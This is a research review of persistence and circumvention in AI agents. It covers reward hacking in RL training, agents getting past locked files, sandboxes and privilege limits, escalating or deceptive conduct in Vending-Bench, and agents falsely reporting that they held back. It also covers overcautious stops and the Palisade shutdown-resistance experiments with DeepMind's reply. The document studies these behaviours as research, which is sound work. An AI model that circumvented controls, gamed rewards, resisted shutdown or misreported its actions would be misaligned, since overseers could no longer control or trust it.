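A long run's setting may matter more than its length. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the scaffold and instructions from Codex, its coding product, can reduce a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If a model had a 1% chance of attacking at each opportunity, a hundredfold reduction would lower the chance of at least one attack in 100 opportunities from 63% to about 1%.

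## Does training teach agents to keep going past a block?

Training can reward an agent for getting past a block it should have reported, and OpenAI has described cases of this. It is less clear whether training on hard tasks also makes agents more persistent in general, the way occasional rewards make animals more persistent.

### How a broken task can teach the wrong lesson

Training an agent with RL takes a very large number of tasks, and some are broken by accident. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of cooperating agents, reports 305 fixes to 114 sets of training environments during one run. Some environments had leaked the answers, and others included problems with no text. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. The share of broken tasks in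 training sets may be higher or lower.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task that has no honest solution. GRPO compares the attempts' scores with each other, so if all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them. But if one attempt leaves the intended route and passes the automatic check, it scores 1, the others score 0, and the average is 0.0625. The simplest version of GRPO weights each attempt by its score minus that average, which is +0.94 for the successful attempt and −0.06 for each of the others. If one of the others was an honest report that the task is impossible, training makes such reports slightly less likely.

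Such successes can affect training even when they are very rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds by an unintended route, about 160 of every 10,000 groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one such success. Training on each of those groups makes the behaviour a little more common, so later groups are more likely to contain it.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

The impossible spreadsheet task of 8 May shows only the start of this process. The agent tried to reach the internet but failed, and OpenAI does not report that the attempt earned a reward.

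In another case, the agent did earn one. It had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" field show a particular date and time, but the site had no way to set this. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser had administrator powers, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. An agent that published the post and explained the problem would presumably have failed the check.

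This can also happen when a task is not broken. OpenAI also describes an agent that had to recreate software it could test but not read. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it exactly and received the reward.

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training. In one of the runs that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, the rate of out-of-bounds probing rose over the period OpenAI examined. Probing was particularly common when tools or internet access that an agent expected were missing or not working. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

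One would expect this if training rewarded probing, but the rate could also have risen because the model became better at finding weaknesses or worked on each task for longer. To rule out these other explanations, OpenAI would need to compare the run with a similar one in which broken tasks had been repaired or removed, and it reports no such comparison.

The evidence for reward hacking is more direct. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks in which cheating could earn the reward. They then gave it short problems from ImpossibleBench, the benchmark of impossible tasks. The model cheated on 3% of these before the training and 38% afterwards, so it applied what it had learned to tasks it had not trained on. On repairs to real software, its cheating rose only slightly. The researchers had chosen training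 tasks that were easy to cheat on, so a few broken tasks in a large training set might have a much weaker effect.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reports that the MiMo model tended to reward hack in early experiments, and warns that RL can reinforce this tendency.

### How often a detour has to work

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies how RL changes a model's response to failure, using small language models trained from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed attempt looks the same whether or not the lock has changed, so the player has to decide when to stop trying the key.

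RL made the models more decisive rather than more stubborn, even though the key usually earns the reward. If a lock changes 5% of the time, it makes sense to try the key again after one failure and switch after two. RL lowered the probability of switching after one failure from 22% to 10% and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%.

This worked only if the models already switched often enough for RL to reward it. When the original games showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the models switched even less than before. With four to eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had even odds of learning the switch if about 35 groups of attempts could be expected to include a successful one. In the example above, where one attempt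 in 1,000 finds an unintended route, it would take about 2,200 groups to produce 35 successes. (The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method.)

In most runs, the model learned to switch tools on either all nine of the puzzle rules the researchers tested or none of them. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for a particular rule during RL, but its probability of switching tools on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

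This game allowed models to switch tools, so the experiment does not show that models learn to break rules in the same way. If they do, a developer could find no sign of a rare workaround in a short training run and still teach it in a longer one.

### Rewards that come only some of the time

Animals that are rewarded only occasionally keep trying longer after the rewards stop than animals that are rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. In a 1945 experiment, Mowrer and Jones trained rats to press a bar for food. Once the food stopped, rats that had earned it with every fourth press made about twice as many presses as rats that had earned it with every press.

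The simple value learner described earlier would do the opposite. Suppose it has the same learning rate as before and stops trying an action when its estimate of the action's value falls below 0.2. If the action always gave a reward of 1, the learner stops after eight failures. If the action gave that reward only half the time, the estimate starts at about 0.5, and the learner stops after five failures.

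*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation, which is that animals respond to the number of expected rewards they have missed. A rat that used to earn food with every fourth press has to press four times to miss one reward. If nothing else mattered, it should make four times as many presses during extinction as a rat that earned food every time. In Mowrer and Jones's experiment it made only about twice as many, so the number of missed rewards cannot be the whole explanation.

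Partial reward may also make it harder to notice that rewards have stopped, since a few failures in a row are normal. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a simulated reinforcement learner that showed the effect. The learner used the time since its last reward to infer which situation it was in.

*Avian Emotions* gives a related explanation based on memory. When trials follow each other closely, an animal may still remember the last missed reward when it next responds. If that response earns food, the animal learns to keep going after a failure. An animal that was always rewarded never has the chance to learn this.

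Amsel's frustration theory attributes the effect to emotion. An animal that is sometimes rewarded while expecting disappointment learns to treat that feeling as a signal to continue. As evidence, Green and colleagues cite a runway experiment in which an anti-anxiety drug eliminated the effect. They also report that persistence can carry over to a different apparatus, response and motivation, which would be surprising if the animals had only learned how often one action was rewarded.

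### Learning that effort pays

In his theory of learned industriousness, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that effort becomes less unpleasant when it regularly leads to a reward, so people rewarded for working hard on one task should work harder on others. In a 1983 experiment, Eisenberger and Masterson had students work on either difficult or easy problems. Those given the difficult ones later persisted longer on another task and cheated less when they had the chance.

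This theory is hard to separate from the explanations of partial reinforcement. A rat that has to press four times for food puts in more effort for each reward, but it also makes more presses without one, and either could explain its later persistence. Students who work on difficult problems likewise get more practice at continuing after a failed attempt.

The result on cheating suggests that an AI agent could learn to persist without learning to break rules. But the students earned their rewards by doing the work, so what they learned is quite different from what an agent learns when it earns its reward by taking over the machine.

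### Does training on hard tasks have the same effect?

RL on tasks with rare success may make agents persistent in the way that partial reinforcement does. This hypothesis hasn't been established, but it is somewhat plausible because an agent may read many error messages before it succeeds at a hard task, and training could teach it to respond to them by trying again. This mechanism resembles the memory explanation and doesn't require a language model to feel frustrated.

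But the comparison is imperfect, because an agent in training usually gets one score at the end of an attempt, so a failed tool call partway through is not a missing reward. The agent is more like a rat that has to press a lever many times for each piece of food. A simpler explanation for any resulting persistence is that training favours whatever earns a reward, so if only long attempts succeed, it will favour long attempts.

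Training can make agents persist when persisting no longer helps. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on trajectories of different lengths. On one task, a model trained with an 8K limit succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 steps on average, while one trained with a 16K limit succeeded in three of eight and took 23. On another task, the 16K model often wrote a working program and then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting issue. The extra persistence did help on tasks that required recovering from errors.

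An agent can also persist because it fails to notice that its goal has changed. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), ordinary RL made agents in all three test environments more likely to keep taking actions suited to their old task after researchers replaced it with a new one. Neither study shows that an agent became more willing to cross a boundary.

### An experiment that could test it

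Researchers could train copies of the same model on sets of tasks of which 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% are solvable. They would then give every copy the same unsolvable tasks and count how many attempts each one makes before stopping. If the hypothesis is right, the copies that saw fewer solvable tasks in training should make more attempts.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing directly from an unsolvable task with no workaround, so researchers would have to give each copy the same amount of practice on solvable tasks. Otherwise, any difference between the copies could come from unequal practice. Researchers could also make success on the solvable tasks less regular, for example by making correct tool calls fail at random, which would be closer to partial reinforcement.

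The experiment should also separate persistence from circumvention. In one version, the unsolvable training tasks would have no workaround, while in the other, a forbidden workaround would earn the reward. Researchers would count permitted attempts and boundary crossings separately. If boundary crossings increased only in the version with a workaround, rewarding the workaround would be the likely cause. If they increased in both, persistence itself might lead agents to break rules. For the final test, researchers could use the design of *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which runs the same tasks with and without pressure to persist. That pressure includes an instruction to finish the job and up to six automatic messages sending the agent back to work if it stops early.

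No known study does all this. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) came close to the first part in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on maths problems, of which 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% were unanswerable. But they rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those problems, so models trained on a larger share of them got more practice at stopping. With no unanswerable problems in training, one model's refusal rate on a separate set of unanswerable questions fell from 30% to 8%.

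Results may also differ between models. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models only on solvable puzzles and maths problems. After this training, the share of unsolvable problems that Llama3-8B recognised fell from 34.6% to 4.1%, while Qwen3-4B's share rose from 38.8% to 62.6%. Both studies tested how models answer questions, not how agents act when a tool fails.

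Even a clear average effect might not help predict what a particular agent will do. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard 90 adults with disabilities would work for a snack or music, mostly by rolling a die. The researchers then stopped the rewards. People who had been willing to work harder persisted more on three of four measures, but the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.30, and a correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation between people. Even after also considering how much work each reward had required and how much of that reward participants had recently had, the researchers could explain less than 30%. They concluded that the measure was not ready to guide treatment. Similarly, a developer who knew what share of training tasks had been solvable might still be unable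 to predict how long a given agent would keep trying.

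## When do agents repeat themselves, stop, or report the problem?

Agents often repeat a failed action even when the error message shows what to change. They stop and report more reliably when told in advance that stopping is acceptable, but some then give up on tasks they would have completed with one more attempt.

### Repeating what has just failed

In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1.5 million lines of logs from a team of agents doing web research. One agent planned the work and passed parts of it to others, which searched the web, analysed material or operated a browser. In over 180 instances, an agent kept retrying a page that had denied it access until it ran out of retries, without trying another site or an archived copy.

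Many of these pages showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. Agents refreshed the pages, which is ordinary retrying, but they also clicked the "verify" button, which is arguably a clumsy attempt to get past a restriction.

The agents also made poor use of error messages. In 70 cases, an agent called a tool by the wrong name and didn't correct itself, although the error listed the valid names. In 310 cases, agents ran out of steps, often because they kept repeating the same call with the same parameters.

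These are counts without a total, so they do not show how common such loops are. The models (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are also old, and the browser agent had at most five steps for each part of a task. An agent that used all five on a blocked page was inflexible, but five steps are too few to call it obsessive.

### Messages that grow more extreme

The best-known examples of agents intensifying their efforts over a longer period come from a simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine to run. The agent ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee.

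Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, but one of its five runs went badly wrong. The agent wrongly believed its orders had already arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also believed the business would end after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the daily fee. It searched for a nonexistent support team and sent an urgent email to an imaginary executive team. Later it sent a "FINAL NOTICE" and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

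According to the AI news site The Decoder, the agent eventually refused all commands on the grounds that this was now a matter for law enforcement. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it, and its threats escalated to an "ABSOLUTE FINAL ULTIMATE TOTAL QUANTUM NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION PREPARATION".

In both cases the obstacle was largely the agent's own mistake, and Sonnet could have solved its problem by waiting for the delivery. The agents' language became more extreme, but they were free to use email. The scaffold probably made things worse for Sonnet, because an automatic message reminded it to keep going whenever it replied without using a tool. The closure notice was message 245 of 1,076, so more than three quarters of the run came after the agent had tried to stop.

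These messages resemble an extinction burst, but models in Vending-Bench more often became less active. Every model used fewer tools per day as the simulation went on, partly because fewer runs lasted that long. On average, every model also stopped making sales before its run ended. For long periods, o3-mini did little except wait for the next day, while the business lost $2 a day.

Newer models face a harder version of the test, which lasts a full simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In *Vending-Bench*, a talk on later results, Petersson (2026) reports more calculated misconduct. Agents fixed prices with competitors, and one invented a rival supplier's offer to get a better deal. In a test described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below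 it.

The models broke the rules because it was profitable, not because they were blocked. Their misconduct shows that newer models can still behave badly in pursuit of a goal, but not how they react when something stops them. Petersson gives no count of breakdowns like Sonnet's in newer models. He also notes that some models recognise they are in a simulation. Anthropic's Fable, for example, considered withholding a refund on the grounds that the customer wasn't real.

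### Recognising when to stop

AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks by Liu and colleagues, covers eight reasons to stop. An agent can notice five of them before it acts: the request lacks a necessary detail, is ambiguous, contains contradictory demands, calls for a high-stakes action, or needs a tool the agent does not have. The other three arise during the task, when an essential tool fails, evidence conflicts, or the agent discovers a new risk.

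An agent that explicitly refuses or asks for clarification passes only if it has also not taken the critical action. For some tasks, *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also requires the agent to identify what is blocking it. A response that does so is more useful to the person who has to fix the problem.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model both acted when it should have and stopped when it should have.

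| Model | All eight categories | Missing tool | Failed tool | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 96.7 | 49.2 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4 | 80.0 | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4 | 86.1 | 63.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 55.6 | 41.1 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4 | 47.7 | 33.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 38.0 | 62.3 | 16.9 |
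| Average of all 17 models | 45.7 | 67 | 56 | 28 |

Agents handled obvious obstacles, such as a missing tool, much better than contradictions they had to notice for themselves. Overall scores are also a poor guide to how an agent handles a particular kind of block. For example, GPT-4o came last overall but did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro when a tool failed.

The two leading models had almost the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and stopped correctly on 65.4% of those it should have declined, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude was the only model that was better at stopping than at acting.

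Agents often failed to stop even after seeing the reason to do so. In the three categories where the problem emerges during the work, 74% of failures came after the problem had appeared in a tool's output. Agents were also not clearly more careful when an action would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

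### Why silence and false success are not safe

In runs where the agent should have stopped, it stopped properly 59.9% of the time. In another 17.8%, it took no critical action but never told the user it was declining the task. It went ahead in 19.7%, and in the remaining 2.6% it acted and then claimed it hadn't.

A silent stop can cause harm even when the agent has done nothing else wrong. Suppose a server's owner asks an agent to copy a database before they wipe the server. The agent cannot get access and ends its run without telling the owner, who then wipes the only copy. Kimi K2.5 stopped silently in 37.6% of the runs in which it should have stopped.

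A false report is more dangerous because it removes the user's reason to check. GPT-5.1 took a critical action and then claimed to have held back in 10.1% of the relevant runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6%. An agent can also mislead someone by inventing information it couldn't obtain. In logs examined by Pei and colleagues, an agent that couldn't read some files wrote, "Let's assume the applicant data contains...", then gave a confident answer based on the invented data.

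An agent that stops silently or invents an answer would pass a test that counts only forbidden actions. To measure whether an agent responds safely when blocked, researchers also have to compare its final message with what it did.

### Telling an agent to stop

The locked-file experiment in *Door's Locked, Try the Window* also tested four additions to the user's request. The table shows how often agents got around the lock on the source file with each addition, with 50 runs per figure. Without any addition, they got around it in 89% to 100% of runs.

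| Addition to the request | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't edit read only files." | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Do not try to get access and create workarounds | 94% | 24% | 22% |
| The same, followed by "Report the issue and stop." | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stop and report if the bug is in a read-only file | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 circumvented the lock about twice as often under the second, stronger warning as under the first. The researchers suggest that models sometimes misread the second warning, which told the agent not to "attempt to get access to it and create workarounds". An agent could read this as an instruction to create a workaround instead of getting access. Both warnings worked better when the test was locked instead of the source, but GPT-5.4 still circumvented the lock in 27% of runs under the first and 33% under the second.

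Only the instructions to stop and report eliminated circumvention in both kinds of task. According to *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, this is because an agent told to report a locked file succeeds by reporting it, whereas an agent told only to make a test pass fails if it stops. This fits the earlier finding by Zhong and colleagues that GPT-5 cheated far less when it could flag an impossible task for a person.

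The zeros are encouraging, but each model had only 160 runs with a stop instruction across both kinds of task. A model with a true rate of 1% would have about a 20% chance of producing no cases in that many runs. Both instructions also described the obstacle in advance. A developer can do that for a file they know is locked, but most blocks are unexpected. The experiment did not test a general instruction to report any obstacle, or whether such an instruction would make agents stop tasks they could have finished.

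### Showing an agent how powerful its tools are

An agent may also choose a less drastic route if it can see how much power each tool gives it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this with the 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench, in which narrow tools fail once and then work. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10", which the agent could ignore.

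Privilege labels had the largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B. It used a high-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones in 38.4% of scenarios without the labels and 19.1% with them. Labels that gave irrelevant information (the tool's typical response time) did not reduce such choices for any of the eight models, so the content of the privilege labels seems to matter.

But most of this improvement was only a delay. The researchers also tried Yang and colleagues' instruction to prefer low privileges and retry first. The table gives the outcomes for Qwen3.5-397B as percentages of scenarios.

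| What the agent received | High-privilege tool used too early | Used after trying every standard tool | Finished without one | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Privilege labels | 19.1 | 53.9 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 7.0 |
| Both | 2.9 | 36.4 | 51.1 | 9.6 |

With labels alone, the agent usually tried all three standard tools and then used a high-privilege one, although every standard tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction reduced escalation more than the labels did, probably because it specified what to do after a failure. With both the labels and the instruction, this model still used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

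### Changing the model or its scaffold

Training can build the same preference into the model. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on examples of careful tool choice and then with RL. The reward was highest for finishing with standard tools and lowest for using a powerful tool without trying a standard one. A failed run could still earn partial credit if the agent had explored the standard tools without escalating unnecessarily, whereas some training gives every failure the same score.

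After training, premature use of high-privilege tools fell to 39.7% for Qwen3-4B, 27.0% for Qwen3-8B (from 64.9%) and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on general knowledge, maths and tool use. However, the reward allowed escalation after enough exploration, and the measure doesn't count the use of a high-privilege tool after every standard one has failed. As with the labels, some of the improvement may therefore be escalation that was only delayed.

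Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their premature use of powerful tools on ordinary tasks. In two other models, this training raised refusals of harmful requests to about 80% or more, but premature use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

Developers can also change the scaffold. OpenAI's preliminary finding is that the Codex scaffold and system prompt can cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler prompts it uses for research. Unlike the research prompts, the Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds.

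OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the result does not show which change mattered. It also does not show whether the agents reported that they were stuck or kept trying inside the sandbox.

A production scaffold does not always restrain an agent. GPT-5.4 got around the locked source file in 99% of runs while running in Codex with its normal system prompt. Codex may have changed since then, and its prompt may discourage attacks on other people's systems more effectively than workarounds in a user's own project.

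### The cost of stopping too soon

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious model that Parkinson and colleagues tested. It used a high-privilege tool too early in 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of scenarios. It typically tried each standard tool once, received three temporary errors, and reported that it could not continue. The report was honest, but calling any of those tools again would have completed the task.

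Guidance meant to prevent errors can make agents stop too soon. Pei and colleagues had a model write short guidelines from the agents' mistakes and add them to the agents' prompts as they worked. With the guidelines in the system prompt, errors on a set of research tasks fell from 1,714 to 1,461 and the success rate rose from 33% to 46%. With the guidelines in the user's message, errors fell to 1,000, but the success rate was only 41%. The researchers think those agents followed the guidelines too strictly and ended their searches early.

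How readily an agent should stop depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an unnecessary stop wastes five minutes of someone's time and a wrong action wastes ten hours, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the action is wrong is above about 0.8%. If the wrong action takes only ten minutes to undo, the threshold rises to 33%. An agent should therefore be quick to report a denied permission on a production database, but it can safely repeat a search that timed out.

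Better guidance can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake. When Parkinson and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to prefer low privileges and retry at the same level first, the share of scenarios it completed rose from 19.9% to 32.0%, and its overall use of high-privilege tools fell from 7.9% to 2.0%.

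## Does persistence show that an agent is pursuing a goal?

Persistence is good evidence of a goal only if the agent adapts its methods to the obstacle and stops once the result is no longer worth having. Even then, the goal may come entirely from the user's request, and the model may have no lasting aim of its own.

### A fixed end and varying means

The psychologist William James gave the classic version of the argument in 1890. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card forever and never go around it. Romeo is drawn to Juliet in much the same way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another route. His goal stays the same while his path changes, and James took this choice of means as the mark of a mind.

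Later writers looked for signs of purpose that an observer could check. In 1932 the psychologist Edward Tolman called behaviour purposive if an animal kept trying until it reached its goal and learned to get there more easily. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite used the word "plasticity" for reaching the same goal by different means in different circumstances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel asked whether one part of a system changes to make up for a disturbance in another.

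Simple objects can pass some of these tests. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, whichever side it starts from. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be able to vary independently. The marble fails this requirement because pushing it uphill creates the force that brings it back. A thermostat meets it, since an open window cools the room and a separate device turns on the heating, but few people would say that a thermostat wants anything.

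A retry loop, a few lines of code that resend a failed request until it succeeds, behaves like the filings. If a programmer adds a list of backup servers, the loop will also try different means, but only those the programmer listed. James himself described a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If an experimenter cuts off that foot, the frog will often use the left one.

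An agent that invents a way around a locked file passes the test more convincingly than any of these, because nobody listed the workaround for it. But the model may have learned from many similar workarounds in training, and an observer cannot easily tell a plan from a well-practised response. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) faced this difficulty in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* with simulated animals searching for food. An animal walking towards food could be planning its route or following a simple rule, so the researchers had to look inside the neural network. There they found information that predicted the animal's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

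### Goal or habit?

Psychologists have a better test of goal pursuit than persistence. They make the outcome less valuable and see whether the action stops. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after the rats ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the rats got the lever back, those that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did.

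The lever delivered no food in this final test, so the rats could not learn during it that pressing brought something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they already knew: what pressing used to produce, and that they no longer wanted it. A rat pressing out of habit would carry on, because nothing bad had ever followed the press itself, so a rat that persists in this test is less likely to be pursuing a goal than one that stops.

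Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In a 1982 study by Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the pellets lost their value, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

An animal could pass the test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on how animals and machines predict the future, points out that an animal could store a prediction of where each action leads and combine it with the outcome's current value. It would then respond to a change in value without working through the steps in between. To detect this, researchers also have to change where the actions lead.

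In a related test, the experimenter delivers food just as often whether or not the rat presses. The food is as good as ever, but pressing no longer affects how much the rat gets, so a rat that presses in order to get food should press less.

### The same tests for an agent

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of making the pellets unpleasant is cancelling its task midway. Suppose an agent is looking for a way past a locked file when the user writes that the program is no longer needed. If the agent was only trying to complete the task, it should stop looking. But a model trained to follow instructions might stop just because the message sounds like an order. A better test would be to tell the agent a fact that makes the workaround pointless, such as that a colleague has already fixed the bug, and let it draw that conclusion itself.

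No known experiment does exactly this. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using web tasks in which the user adds to, corrects or withdraws part of a request about 60% of the way through. After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 met the new request in 89 of 165 tasks (54%). In matched runs without the correction, it met that request in only 4.

The agent's behaviour therefore depended heavily on what the user currently wanted, which does not fit a rigid habit. The failures are harder to interpret. In one, the user gave a new starting point while an agent was comparing travel times on a map. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the wrong comparison. It may have been acting out of habit, or it may have lost track of what was on the page.

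*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to the second test. An agent based on gpt-oss-20b moved through a maze described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time.

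So the agent mostly treated the key as a means to an end, though it was still somewhat drawn to the key itself. This attraction may arise because keys are usually worth collecting in games. It differs somewhat from an overtrained rat's habit, since the agent had not practised collecting keys in the experiment. The matched comparisons in *Instrumental Choices* are consistent with this result, because agents mostly ignored a permitted shortcut that did not help with their task.

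### Rival explanations of a workaround

An agent that gets around a lock could be doing so for several reasons, each of which predicts a different response when something changes.

| Explanation | Why the agent gets around the lock | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task taken literally | The user asked for a repair | It stops if the repair is no longer needed |
| Ambiguous instructions | It is unclear whether the repair or the lock matters more | It stops if the user says which comes first |
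| Learned habit | Training rewarded similar workarounds | It may continue even when the workaround is useless |
| Role-play | The situation resembles a puzzle or a story about a rebellious machine | It stops if the situation no longer suggests that role |
| A lasting goal of the model's own | The workaround serves something the model wants in general | Similar behaviour appears in new sessions with unrelated tasks |

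More than one of these explanations can be true. In the locked-file experiment, circumvention fell to zero when agents were told to report the problem and stop. That fits the first two explanations, and it means any habit was weak enough for an instruction to override. In the Hugging Face incident, the reasons agents gave were mostly about the scorer, which suggests that training to earn a score also plays a part.

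Role-play is especially hard to rule out. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose asking an identical copy of the model to play the suspected character, without the experience that supposedly caused the behaviour. If the copy behaves the same way, role-play remains a possible explanation. They also recommend starting a new conversation with nothing carried over, to test whether the behaviour depended on the text of the old one. Behaviour that remains must come from the model's weights, but habits are in the weights too, so this test alone can't show that the agent has a goal.

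Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms, such as "anxious" or "helpless", or that induce a comparable state in them. None of the studies ruled out that the model was continuing a familiar kind of text. Only three tested a psychological theory against rival theories, and none of those tests was conclusive.

Animal researchers have had the same trouble explaining passivity, the opposite of persistence. Dogs that received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another was that passivity is the natural response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Schulz and Scheuber note that decades of behavioural experiments could not show which theory was right. Researchers made progress by silencing a brain region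 in rats while the rats were ending their shocks. The next day, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which the second theory predicted.

### The shutdown dispute

In July 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotage attempts to turn them off. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled or altered the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs.

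Critics objected that the models had conflicting instructions, since they could not finish the problems if they allowed the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues therefore made the instructions clearer. Resistance fell, but codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs after being told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Models from Anthropic and Google complied whenever they were told to allow the shutdown.

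Schlatter and colleagues also looked for signs of a survival drive. Telling the models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown substantially increased resistance in every model tested. The models may have wanted to survive, but the warning also resembles lines from films about rebellious computers. The researchers think the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its write-up, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, uses a stricter measure than Palisade's. The model counted as complying only if it immediately took the step that triggered the shutdown, so trying to save its answers first counted as a failure. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

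| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the maths task is finished | 100% |

The last row resembles a devaluation test. The model had already submitted its answers, so staying on could not help it with the task, and it never resisted. The fourth row is the most direct evidence against a strong survival drive, because a model with such a drive should have resisted being wiped and replaced. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs of each model.

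The DeepMind team also read Gemini's reasoning. In 89% of the runs where the model had been told to allow a shutdown but did not comply at once, the reasoning included speculation about whether the message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume the announcement is another puzzle.

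A commenter on Palisade's post told the models they would earn points for allowing the shutdown, and they resisted in only 1 of 400 runs. The commenter had adjusted the wording by testing it on two of these models, so the result may not hold for others. Still, it suggests that the models were behaving as if someone were grading them.

Palisade replied that there was less disagreement than people thought. Its researchers had not claimed that a survival drive caused the behaviour, and they agree that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete the task. But they maintain that clear instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model. They also argue that a determined researcher can always find some prompt that removes a particular behaviour, so one successful prompt is weak evidence of why the behaviour occurred. The DeepMind team does not claim that its instructions would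 work everywhere, but it found that Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than its own in the DeepMind set-up.

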